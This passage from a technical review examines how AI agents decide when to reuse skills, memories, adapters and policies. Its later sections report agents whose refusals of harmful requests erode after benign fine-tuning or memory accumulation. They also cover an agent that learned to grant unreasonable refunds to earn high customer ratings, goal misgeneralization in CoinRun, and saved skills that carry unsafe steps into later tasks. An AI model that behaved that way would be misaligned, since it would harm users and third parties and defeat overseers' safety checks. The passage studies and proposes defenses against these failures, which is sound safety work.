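With 12 subsets, a typical skill is present in about five runs per task and absent from about seven. The variance of a success rate over n runs is at most 1/(4n), so the standard deviation of a single score is at most

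√(¼ × (1/5 + 1/7)) ≈ 0.29

Averaging eight scores reduces this error to 0.29/√8 ≈ 0.10 if the weights are equal and the errors independent. But the errors are not fully independent, because every task uses the same 12 subsets. If a useless skill shares most of its subsets with a very useful one, it will get good scores on every task where the useful one helps. On the other hand, 0.29 is a worst case, and tasks that the agent always solves or always fails add no noise.

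With a standard deviation of 0.10, the estimated effect of a skill that does nothing would fall below the −0.10 threshold about one time in six. On the harder tasks, where masking was active, ASSAY hid an average of 5.5 skills per task, or about 5% of the library. Chance alone could hide that many if the standard deviation were 0.06, so the number of hidden skills is not evidence that they were harmful.

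The evidence that over 90% of skills help on some tasks and hurt on others is also weak. The 90% figure counts skills whose scores differ by at least 0.40, but in Wang and colleagues' simulation, noise alone produced differences that large almost every time. Their test would detect a true effect of 0.30 only 38.5% of the time. Using 30 subsets would raise this to 80% and require 450 runs per model, while using 50 would raise it to 98% and require 750.

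A better test hid the skills with the highest scores instead, which lowered performance by 4.7 points. This suggests that the scores contain useful information. But they measure a skill's effect when the library holds about 40% of the other skills, whereas in use it holds nearly all of them. The scores therefore give too little weight to conflicts between two skills.

#### Masking and the handwritten templates

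ASSAY also adds five handwritten templates to the library and never hides them. On AppWorld, they cover paging through lists, checking data before acting, checking an answer before submitting it, logging in, and identifying people across apps. Wang and colleagues added the components one at a time with GPT-5.1 on AppWorld's easier set of 168 tasks.

| Configuration | Success | Change |
|---|---|---|
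| Agent alone | 61.9% | – |
| With templates | 67.9% | +6.0 |
| With templates and library repair | 69.9% | +2.0 |
| With templates, library repair and masking | 77.4% | +7.5 |

Masking made the largest difference, but the size of that difference is uncertain. If adding masking changed the outcome of a fifth of the tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to 14 points. The templates' gain is also uncertain, because the paper gives inconsistent figures for the agent's success rate without skills. One is 61.9%, but the average across four equal groups of the same tasks is 65.5%, which would reduce the templates' gain to 2.4 points.

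This was the only such test, so nobody knows how much of the 16.5-point lead over ACE on the harder set comes from masking. Wang and colleagues did not test ACE with the templates added. Because a few general templates take much less work than 180 runs per model, an operator should try them first and then measure what masking adds.

### SkillApt: using paired results for one skill

ASSAY estimates the effects of about a hundred skills from the same few runs, while the SkillApt controller evaluates one proposed skill at a time. Guo and colleagues tested SkillApt on logic and medical calculation, using 20 skills. For each skill, they ran GPT-5.6 Terra on 12 past questions with and without the skill, then tested the controller on eight new questions.

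As in the paired score described earlier, each past question has a result y of 1 for a helpful flip, 0 for a harmful flip and ½ for a tie. For a new question, SkillApt takes the skill's five past questions with the most similar wording and calculates

p = (0.5 + Σ wⱼyⱼ) / (1 + Σ wⱼ)

where wⱼ is the cosine similarity between the new question and past question j, with negative values set to zero. The 0.5 and the 1 act as an extra tied case with a weight of 1. SkillApt loads the skill only if p is above 0.5. Here is an invented decision:

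| Past question | Similarity w | Correct run | y | wy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | With the skill only | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both | ½ | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.4 | Without the skill only | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | Both | ½ | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.2 | Neither | ½ | 0.10 |
| Total | 2.0 | | | 1.10 |

The score is (0.5 + 1.10)/(1 + 2.0) = 0.533, so SkillApt loads the skill. Ties pull the score towards 0.5 but can't move it past it, so the decision depends only on whether the total similarity of the helpful cases (0.6 here) is larger than that of the harmful ones (0.4).

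SkillApt loads a skill if at least one of the five cases is helpful and none is harmful. A single helpful result may be luck, because each past question had only one run per condition. If question 1 came out as a tie on a rerun, the score would fall to 1.3/3 = 0.433 and SkillApt would skip the skill.

#### Cost

Guo and colleagues compared SkillApt with a zero-shot controller, in which the same language model reads the question and the skill and decides, without seeing any past results, whether to load the skill. The table covers the 160 new questions.

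| Policy | Correct | Skill loaded | Tokens per answer | Tokens per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never load | 81.9% | 0% | 856 | 0 |
| Always load | 91.3% | 100% | 1,823 | 0 |
| Zero-shot controller | 91.3% | 98.8% | 1,812 | 1,901 |
| SkillApt | 91.3% | 26.3% | 1,189 | 0 |

SkillApt was as accurate as always loading the skill and used about 635 fewer tokens per question. The zero-shot controller was a poor choice here because it loaded almost every skill and used another 1,901 tokens to decide. But collecting SkillApt's evidence took 480 runs and about 640,000 tokens, so it would save tokens overall compared with always loading only after about 1,000 new questions, or 50 per skill.

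#### Harm

The main test provides little evidence about harm, because loading the skill turned a right answer into a wrong one on only three of the 160 questions. SkillApt skipped the skill on all three, but also on three of the 18 questions where the skill would have corrected an answer.

The second set of 240 questions, on 12 other skills, included 20 where loading did harm.

| Policy | Logic, correct of 160 | Medical calculation, correct of 80 | Harmful loads, of 20 |
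|---|---|---|---|
| Never load | 124 | 73 | 0 |
| Always load | 140 | 63 | 20 |
| Zero-shot controller | 138 | 64 | 19 |
| SkillApt | 136 | 73 | 3 |

SkillApt had the highest total, but it succeeded in medical calculation because its default is not to load a skill. It had only one to four past questions for each medical skill, and its score never rose above 0.5, so it never loaded one. In logic, where it had more evidence, it did slightly worse than always loading. In a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, SkillApt loaded the skill on all five questions where the skill did harm. These results show fairly well that paired evidence can reduce unnecessary loading, but not that it reliably prevents harm.

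#### What similarity contributes

In a separate experiment, the system had to find suitable skills among 26,262. A variant that used only the similarity between question and skill answered 84.7% of 111 questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for SkillApt (one question fewer) and 79.3% without skills. But the variant loaded a skill for every question, while SkillApt did so for 31.5% of them. This is probably because the variant's score, (1 + cosine)/2, is above 0.5 for any positive cosine, so it can rank skills but will rarely reject all of them.

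Choosing past questions by similarity may also add little. When Guo and colleagues used the first five past questions for each skill instead of the five most similar, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 89.4%, a difference of three questions, and the loading rate hardly changed. Most of the selectivity in loading skills seems to come from having paired results at all.

### Training the model to decide

SkillApt makes one decision per question, but in a longer task the agent must also choose when to call a skill. A skill for heating an object fails if the agent calls it before picking the object up. SelSkill, from Chen and colleagues, therefore trains the language model itself to decide at each step whether to call a skill.

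The training uses two kinds of comparison. One pairs a successful attempt at a task with a failed attempt at the same task. The other starts from a point where the model was unsure what to write next and runs the task to the end twice, once with a skill call and once without. Chen and colleagues prefer the continuation that succeeds, or the shorter one if both succeed, and discard the pair if both fail. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, then makes the preferred behaviour more likely. For the second kind of comparison, the training counts only the model's first three turns after the starting point, to focus on the decision whether to call a skill.

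| Tasks and model | No skills | Skills, no SelSkill training | Skills, with SelSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, Qwen3-4B | 66.4% | 69.5% | 77.3% |
| Household tasks, Qwen3-8B | 78.9% | 75.8% | 86.7% |
| Function calling, Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 18.5% | 24.2% |

Before SelSkill training, using skills made the 8B model worse at household tasks. After training, the model called 0.44 skills per task instead of 2.55 and did better with skills than without them. On function-calling tasks, skill calls rose from 0.73 to 1.01 per task, so SelSkill doesn't simply discourage skill use.

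Chen and colleagues did not give the no-skill agent the same amount of preference training, so some of the gain over it may come from the extra training rather than from better decisions about skills. But the 8B model reached only 75.0% when trained on whole attempts alone, so the step-level comparisons do seem to matter.

Simpler approaches worked less well. Telling the 8B model to avoid unnecessary calls lowered its success rate from 75.8% to 71.9%, and giving it an explicit option to skip lowered the rate to 70.3%. A separate classifier trained to choose between calling and skipping reached 79.7%, barely above the no-skill result.

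SelSkill requires access to the model's weights. Training the 8B model took about 14 hours on eight A100 GPUs, after 30 hours of initial reinforcement learning. A fourth round of training lowered the success rate from 86.7% to 85.2%.

### Writing the conditions into the skill

An operator who can't retrain the model can write down when each skill applies. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, do this with boundary-aware skill memory, or BASM. As well as a goal, a procedure and a list of tools, each skill has four further fields:

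- Applicability conditions state when the procedure is safe to use.
- Risk cues describe signs that a similar-looking situation is different.
- Avoidance rules list actions to avoid in particular situations.
- Recovery notes explain how to correct a failed step.

A language model writes the skills from successful attempts and uses failed ones, where available, for the last three fields. When the agent proposes an action, a checker compares it with the fields and can block or revise it. If an action fails, a repair step adds a relevant hint to the agent's context. These are the results on AppWorld's easier set of 168 tasks:

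| Version | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 29.8% | 62.5% |
| Procedures only | 33.3% | 66.1% |
| Procedures and applicability conditions | 33.3% | 60.1% |
| All fields, without the repair step | 29.2% | Not reported |
| Full BASM | 36.3% | 76.2% |

Adding only applicability conditions didn't help the smaller model and left the larger one four tasks below its no-skill baseline. The full system did best with both models, so on long tasks the conditions seem to need the other fields and the repair step. The full system gained up to 23.8 points over an agent with no skills, though the paper's abstract describes this as a gain over other skill memories. Its largest lead over procedures alone was 10.7 points.

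The evidence is weaker on function calling. With Qwen3-32B, BASM solved one more task out of 800 than procedures alone. When Lin and colleagues padded the procedures to the same length as BASM's skills, the two versions won about equally often. On AgentDojo, a set of tool-use tasks with attempted attacks, BASM also lowered Qwen3-8B's success at its assigned tasks from 41.0% to 35.9%, though procedures alone lowered it further, to 31.5%.

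Lin and colleagues also measured how much higher Qwen3-8B's raw next-word score was for an unsuitable tool than for the best acceptable choice. The gap was 7.3 without skills, 10.7 with two retrieved procedures and 2.3 with BASM. Procedures padded to the same length gave 5.1, so the content of the added fields mattered as well as their length. But the gap was still positive with BASM, so on average the model still scored the wrong tool higher before any checker intervened.

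No published study seems to have compared SelSkill and BASM directly. Guo and colleagues tested a simplified form of written conditions, derived from the same past questions that SkillApt used. It answered 85.6% correctly, compared with 91.3% for SkillApt, but it lacked much of BASM, including the repair step. Written conditions have the advantage that people can read and correct them, and can add conditions for known dangers before any agent encounters them. But the agent or checker still has to apply them, and in the stock-order case the agent ignored an instruction that would have prevented the mistake.

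### Setting the default, threshold and fallback

SkillApt skips a skill when evidence is limited, while ASSAY keeps a skill unless it has evidence of harm. Neither default is right for every type of task. In the second set of questions from Guo and colleagues, always loading skills gained 16 correct answers on 160 logic questions and lost 10 on 80 medical calculation questions. An operator should therefore choose a default for each type of task, based on a paired test of many skills together.

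SkillApt could include this default in its formula by replacing the extra tied case with the average for the type of task. The logic gain of 10 points corresponds to a paired score of 0.55, and the medical loss of 12.5 points to 0.44. The average should also have a weight greater than 1. With an average of 0.55 and a weight of 5, one harmful past case with a similarity of 0.4 gives

p = (5 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0) / (5 + 0.4) = 0.51

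and the agent still loads the skill. A second such case lowers the score to 0.47, and the agent skips it. With a weight of 1, the first case would have been enough to block the skill. Guo and colleagues did not test this change, so an operator would need to check it on new tasks.

The threshold should depend on what loading costs. A paired score of p corresponds to a net gain in accuracy of 2(p − 0.5). If a correct answer is worth V and loading costs c, the break-even threshold is

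0.5 + c / (2V)

If loading a skill costs 2 cents, the threshold is 0.51 when a correct answer is worth $1 and 0.60 when it is worth 10 cents. These values are approximate because SkillApt's score is not a calibrated probability. In the main test, raising the threshold to 0.6 reduced loading to 10.0% of questions and accuracy to 86.3%. Lowering it to 0.4 resulted in loading for every question without improving accuracy.

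This formula gives a new error and a missed correction equal weight. If breaking a working task does three times as much harm as fixing a failing one does good, each harmful case should count three times. In the decision above, the harmful total would then be 1.2, compared with 0.6 for the helpful case, so the agent should skip the skill.

A fallback also needs testing before an operator relies on it. GPT-5.1, for example, did worse with ACE's full library than with no skills. ASSAY returns to the full library when masking would hide too much. Wang and colleagues argue that ASSAY therefore can't make an agent worse than it was at an earlier stage, but the agent could still do worse than it would with no skills. A safer fallback is whichever option did best in a paired test, whether that is no skills, a few general templates or the last tested library.

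Skipping a skill produces no evidence of how the task would have gone with it, so an agent that skips by default can't correct a bad default from ordinary use. Operators should occasionally run a task both with and without the skill, preferably in a test environment. Guo and colleagues reached 90.6% accuracy with six past questions per skill and 91.3% with 12, so a few of these paired runs may be enough to start. Pairs with different outcomes are also worth repeating, because they decide whether the skill loads. Only 30 of the 240 evidence pairs had different outcomes, so repeating each once would have added 60 runs to the original 480.

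Evidence from one model should not be used to decide whether another model loads a skill. Guo and colleagues ran 80 questions with both GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 17 of them, the skill was worth loading for one model but not the other.

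## Keeping reuse from carrying unsafe behaviour

Screening skills only by task success will let through skills that make an agent better at its work but also more likely to do harm, so safety needs a separate test.

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) measured both effects for skills stored in network weights. They further trained (fine-tuned) language models on harmless records of agents using websites, then gave them ordinary and harmful web tasks. Each cell shows the rate before and after fine-tuning.

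| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

An agent completes a harmful task only if it doesn't refuse and is also able to do the task:

harmful completion rate = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate when it doesn't refuse

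Before fine-tuning, Llama attempted 68.3% of the harmful tasks and completed 34.9% of those, or 23.8% of all the tasks. Afterwards, it attempted 92.1% and completed 67.2% of those, or 61.9% of the total. Lost refusals account for 8 to 16 points of the 38-point rise, depending on which of the two rates we change first in the calculation, and greater competence accounts for the rest. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often after fine-tuning, so their whole increase came from competence. Judged by refusals alone, Qwen would have seemed safer, although it completed four times as many harmful tasks.

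Greater competence doesn't fully explain the rise in harmful behaviour. After fine-tuning on coding records, Llama's success rate on ordinary tasks stayed at 71.8%, while its completion rate on harmful coding tasks rose from 43.4% to 66.1% and its refusal rate fell from 15.2% to 2.6%.

Checking the training data for harmful actions may not prevent unsafe behaviour. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes tests of whether Llama 3.3 70B would leak information while pursuing a goal. The original model leaked in 4.6% of cases, compared with 15.5% after fine-tuning on tool-use records generated to be harmless and about 24% after fine-tuning on adversarial records. Filtering the adversarial records made no meaningful difference. The effect appeared only in specific settings, so a general safety test could miss it.

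### Repairing and combining reused weights

Refusals usually begin with a phrase such as "I can't", so Hahm and colleagues started every response from the fine-tuned Llama model with those words. The model then refused every harmful web task, but its success at ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Their method, PING, searches for an opening that reduces ordinary performance less. A language model generates 5 openings in each of 20 rounds, and the system keeps the one with the highest combined score for completing ordinary tasks and refusing harmful ones. On average, PING raised refusals of harmful requests by 68.3 points on web tasks and 44.6 on coding tasks, and lowered ordinary performance by 1.8 points.

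Engineers often reuse fine-tuning as an adapter, a small set of changes that they add to a model's weights. The common LoRA method replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, B and A together contain about 66,000 numbers, while W contains 16.8 million. Adapters are therefore easy to share, but they are harder for the recipient to make safe. One remedy is to mix safety examples into the adapter's training data, but as *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) points out, people who reuse an adapter often have neither good safety data nor access to the original training data.

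Other methods repair the adapter after training. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) uses the difference between a safety-trained model and one without that training to define a safe direction for each layer, then removes the adapter layers that depart too far from it. *CSULoRA* (2026) proposes a smaller correction that weakens an adapter's less safe components without discarding whole layers. Both methods assess safety by comparing weights, so an engineer still has to test the repaired model's behaviour.

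Merging several fine-tuned models into one can also weaken safety behaviours. The simplest method averages their changes to the original weights, so a model with larger changes has more influence. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) trained one copy of a small model to recognise harmful prompts and another to refuse them. With all four merging methods tested, the merged model kept the refusals but lost most of its ability to recognise harm. The refusal model's changes were four to five times larger in each layer. The experiment used only one small model, but it shows that merging doesn't necessarily blend safety behaviours evenly.

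Merging models can also spread unsafe behaviour. According to *AlignMerge* (2025), Hammoud and colleagues found that a single misaligned model can dominate the merged model's safety behaviour while barely changing its task scores. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of its parts did. Engineers should therefore test a merged model as a new model, even if every part passed its own tests.

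### Competence with the wrong goal

A trained policy can also become unsafe without any harmful request. In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward and, during training, was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end.

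The success rate can hide this failure because the coin is often on the agent's path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that even this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava better. Someone who saw only the 59.1% might conclude that the agent was pursuing the coin with moderate skill.

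More varied training can help. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

#### How rare cases let the wrong goal survive

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why training may not correct a mistaken goal. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the intended and mistaken goals call for different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. A policy that pursues the mistaken goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may therefore produce this policy. If the goals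 call for different behaviour in 90% of levels after deployment, and the policy loses more than 0.8 on each of those, its average loss exceeds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Their remedy is to train mainly on levels with high regret, which is the best achievable return minus the agent's return. A policy that ignores the intended goal has high regret on those rare levels, so they become more common in training. In theory, if a policy's worst expected regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best achievable on any mixture of the available levels.

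Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze environments. With ordinary training on random levels, agents in two of them pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third, about 1% was enough. Regret-based training usually worked with fewer such levels, but one version did worse than ordinary training in the most complex maze because it estimated the best achievable return poorly. Regret-based training also needs correct rewards on the rare levels. The required share varied so much that an engineer can't rely on the 2% that worked in CoinRun.

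#### Goals that survive retraining

Retraining a policy for a new task may not remove its old goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour in a maze, then trained copies of them to reach a different object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. The retrained agents still favoured features of their first goal, even when the second goal shared none of them.

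If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new goal's other features. For example, an agent that first learned to reach red crosses and then black crosses might rely on the shape and learn little about the colour. Reversing the order of training could also change the agent's final preferences considerably.

It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents generally relied on shape more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it followed colour and chose the gem 89% of the time. These experiments used simple mazes, but the results suggest testing a reused policy in situations where its old and new goals conflict.

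### Harmless experience that weakens refusals

An agent's safety can also decline when its weights stay fixed and its memory contains only harmless tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had agents collect experience from ordinary web and household tasks. They then tested the agents on harmful tasks, adding the three most relevant memories to the context at each step. The study covered seven models and three safety benchmarks, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the agents had complied.

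Harmful compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.8 to 14 points. On the web benchmark BrowserART, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When agents kept adding to their memory as they worked, harmful compliance rose early and stayed high, even in longer experiments of more than 800 steps.

Longer contexts can themselves make models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same total length. These are the average rates of harmful compliance for the five models in this comparison:

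| Benchmark | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

Length alone therefore had little effect. The control is imperfect because more detailed system instructions might make an agent more careful, which would hide some of the harm caused by the added length. Replacing the memories with neutral text would have been a better control.

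Zhao and colleagues also examined cases where memories changed a safe response into an unsafe one. Some memories contained steps, such as lighting a fire, that were harmless where the agent learned them but dangerous in the new situation. Others encouraged the agent to carry on with a task. In a smaller group of cases, the agent learned the right output format from the memories and could then complete a harmful task it had previously failed. Learning the format accounted for 39% of the household cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Retrieving more memories made GPT-4o less safe, even though each one was harmless.

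Adding memories of refusals is only a partial remedy. When Zhao and colleagues included experience from 50 harmful tasks, memories of carrying out the tasks made the agent less safe, while memories of refusing them reduced the harm. But the refusal memories also made the agent refuse ordinary tasks, which lowered its success rate.

#### When memory rewards a bad shortcut

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) reports a much larger loss of refusals in a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent spent three rounds repairing software and saving the strategies it had used, its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent neither refused nor completed the remaining quarter, so counting only completed requests would understate how often it tried to comply.

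Telling the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it should decide independently raised refusals to 66.9% and lowered harmful completions to 13.1%. This instruction is easy to add, but it recovered only 12.5 of the 45 percentage points by which refusals had fallen.

Memory can also teach an agent to please users at someone else's expense. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe decisions rose sharply by round 60. The researchers used only 10 test requests per check, so the exact timing of the rise is uncertain. A gate based on customer ratings would have counted the original refund as a success and kept the memory of it.

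#### Safe tools in the wrong place

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents could safely reuse their own tools. In each of 25 cases, the agent first did an ordinary task, for which it might write a tool, and then a similar task with a security risk. On average across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The tool was faulty in 34.5% of cases, and the agent used a sound tool unsafely in another 31.0%. Checking tools only when an agent writes them would therefore miss nearly half of these failures.

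In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal information from customer records and then used it on medical records. The tool removed names and phone numbers but left ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

### Unsafe steps inside useful skills

Zhao and colleagues' main experiments used harmless memories. A more direct risk is that an agent completes a harmful task and saves the procedure as a skill. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a skill would cause harm in later, harmless tasks. It used 525 tasks in 25 sequences. In each sequence, the agent updated its skill library over 18 tasks, half of them harmful, then attempted three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the library carried over to that session, so any harm it introduced could be traced to a saved skill.

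The tests covered four agents and six methods of writing and updating skills, in 21 combinations. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 did harm there. Compared with the same agents without skill updates, success at harmless tasks during learning rose in 15 combinations, and completion of harmful tasks rose in 17.

Success is a poor test of safety. With the AutoSkill method, the Codex agent completed 64 of the 75 harmless tasks in the new session (85.3%) but did harm in 22 (29.3%). At least 11 tasks were therefore both successful and harmful (64 + 22 − 75 = 11), and a gate based on success would count them in the skill's favour.

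The evidence is weaker for some of the 15 harmful combinations. For example, the OpenClaw agent did harm in two of 75 tasks with the SkillsVote method and in one with no skills. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger, because replacing the harmful learning tasks with harmless ones reduced average harm in the new session from 13.1% to 1.5%.

Even a few harmful learning tasks seemed to be enough to raise harm in the new session. For two combinations, harm in that session averaged 16.0% with no harmful learning tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. However, the 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the near-zero harm the same study found for agents without skill updates.

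### Checking skills when agents write and retrieve them

Mao and colleagues propose SafeEvolve, which adds safety checks to an existing method of writing skills. When the agent writes a skill, one model reads it along with its history, gives it a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks any unsafe passages. A second model may delete those passages or narrow an instruction, but it can't add text. The repaired version replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. If the repair fails, the original still enters the library, with its risk recorded.

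When the agent later needs a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by estimated usefulness minus risk. A skill with a usefulness of 0.8 and a risk of 0.5 would score 0.3 and rank below one with a usefulness of 0.6 and a risk of 0.1, which would score 0.5. After a harmful outcome, the system raises the harm count of every skill the agent had retrieved. It retires a skill if its harm count or risk gets too high or its usefulness gets too low.

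A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, is designed to preserve more useful steps. It accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a small set of harmless tasks, and it puts doubtful skills into a reversible quarantine before retiring them.

Mao and colleagues compared SafeEvolve and its utility-only version with other protections on OpenClaw, averaging the results for two skill-writing methods. The utility-only version uses the same controls as SafeEvolve but receives only information about usefulness.

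| Protection | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm in new session | Harmless tasks completed in new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Utility-only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

With SafeEvolve, the agent did harm in 4.0% of new-session tasks instead of 21.3%, and retrieved an unsafe skill in 8.7% instead of 35.3%. SafeEvolve lowered success at harmless tasks by only 0.4 points during learning, but by 12.7 points in the new session. SafeEvolve-UP recovered most of that loss.

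SecureClaw, which audits an OpenClaw installation against fixed security rules, looks like a better compromise than SafeEvolve in this test. With SecureClaw, the agent did harm in only one more of the 150 new-session tasks than with SafeEvolve, and it completed 29 more tasks. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is that the agent retrieved far fewer unsafe skills, which might matter more over a longer period.

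The retirement rule also seems to make the agent much less successful at harmless tasks. Without the rule, success at those tasks rose from 40.7% to 60.7%, while harm rose by only two tasks in 150, from 4.0% to 5.3%. These protections all do little when the current request is itself harmful. SafeEvolve reduced the share of harmful tasks completed during learning only from 70.4% to 66.0%, so an agent needs other safeguards against such requests.

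All the agents ran on one base model, MiniMax-M2.7, and other models might write, retrieve or follow unsafe skills at different rates. Language models judged the outcomes. On 450 records that three people had labelled, a second, independent model judge agreed with the majority 93.6% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. This agreement supports the large reduction in harm, but disagreement on about 6% of the records makes it hard to distinguish protections with harm rates between 4% and 5.3%.

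### A safety check for reuse

An operator can combine these findings into a check that a skill must pass before an agent uses it on real tasks. The check belongs with the tests for admitting skills to a library, and it applies equally to policies, adapters and memories.

To test whether a skill makes an agent less safe, evaluators should run the same harmful requests several times with and without it, keeping everything else fixed. They should count refusals, failed attempts and completed harm separately, because a more competent agent can do more harm even if it refuses just as often. They should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to detect excessive refusals. Harm and usefulness need separate limits, because in a score that adds them together, a 20-point gain in task success can cancel out a 20-point drop in refusals of harmful requests.

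Finding no harm in a small number of tests is weak evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent does no harm in n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of harm is about 3/n. After 75 harmless tests, the true rate could still be 4%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 harmless tests.

Evaluators should test the sensitive parts of the target, including private data, payments, deletions and physical hazards, wherever the agent will encounter them. They should also test a policy in environments that separate the intended goal from likely substitutes, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. For a written skill, they should study the failures and also check successful runs for harmful side effects. They should repeat the tests as the agent's memory grows, since one misleading success can change its behaviour.

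**A reused skill should run with only the permissions its new task needs.** A skill written by an agent with full access to a company's files shouldn't bring that access to a task that only requires reading one folder. Software outside the language model should enforce these limits, so that a memory that weakens the model's refusals can't change the limits too. An agent can still misuse the actions it is allowed to take, so some actions need narrower limits. For example, a customer-service agent might be allowed to issue refunds of up to $50 but need a person's approval for anything larger.

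**Withdrawing skills after harm.** After a serious incident, the operator should immediately disable every skill that the agent had loaded. SafeEvolve counts the harm equally against all of them, so the operator should then rerun the task in an isolated test environment, first without any skills and then with each one alone. If no single skill reproduces the harm, the operator should test combinations. Skills that helped cause the harm, and any later skills that copied the unsafe step, should stay out of use until a repaired version passes the full check. If the harm comes from fine-tuned weights, the operator can't fix it by removing a single file and needs a saved copy of the model from before the fine-tuning.
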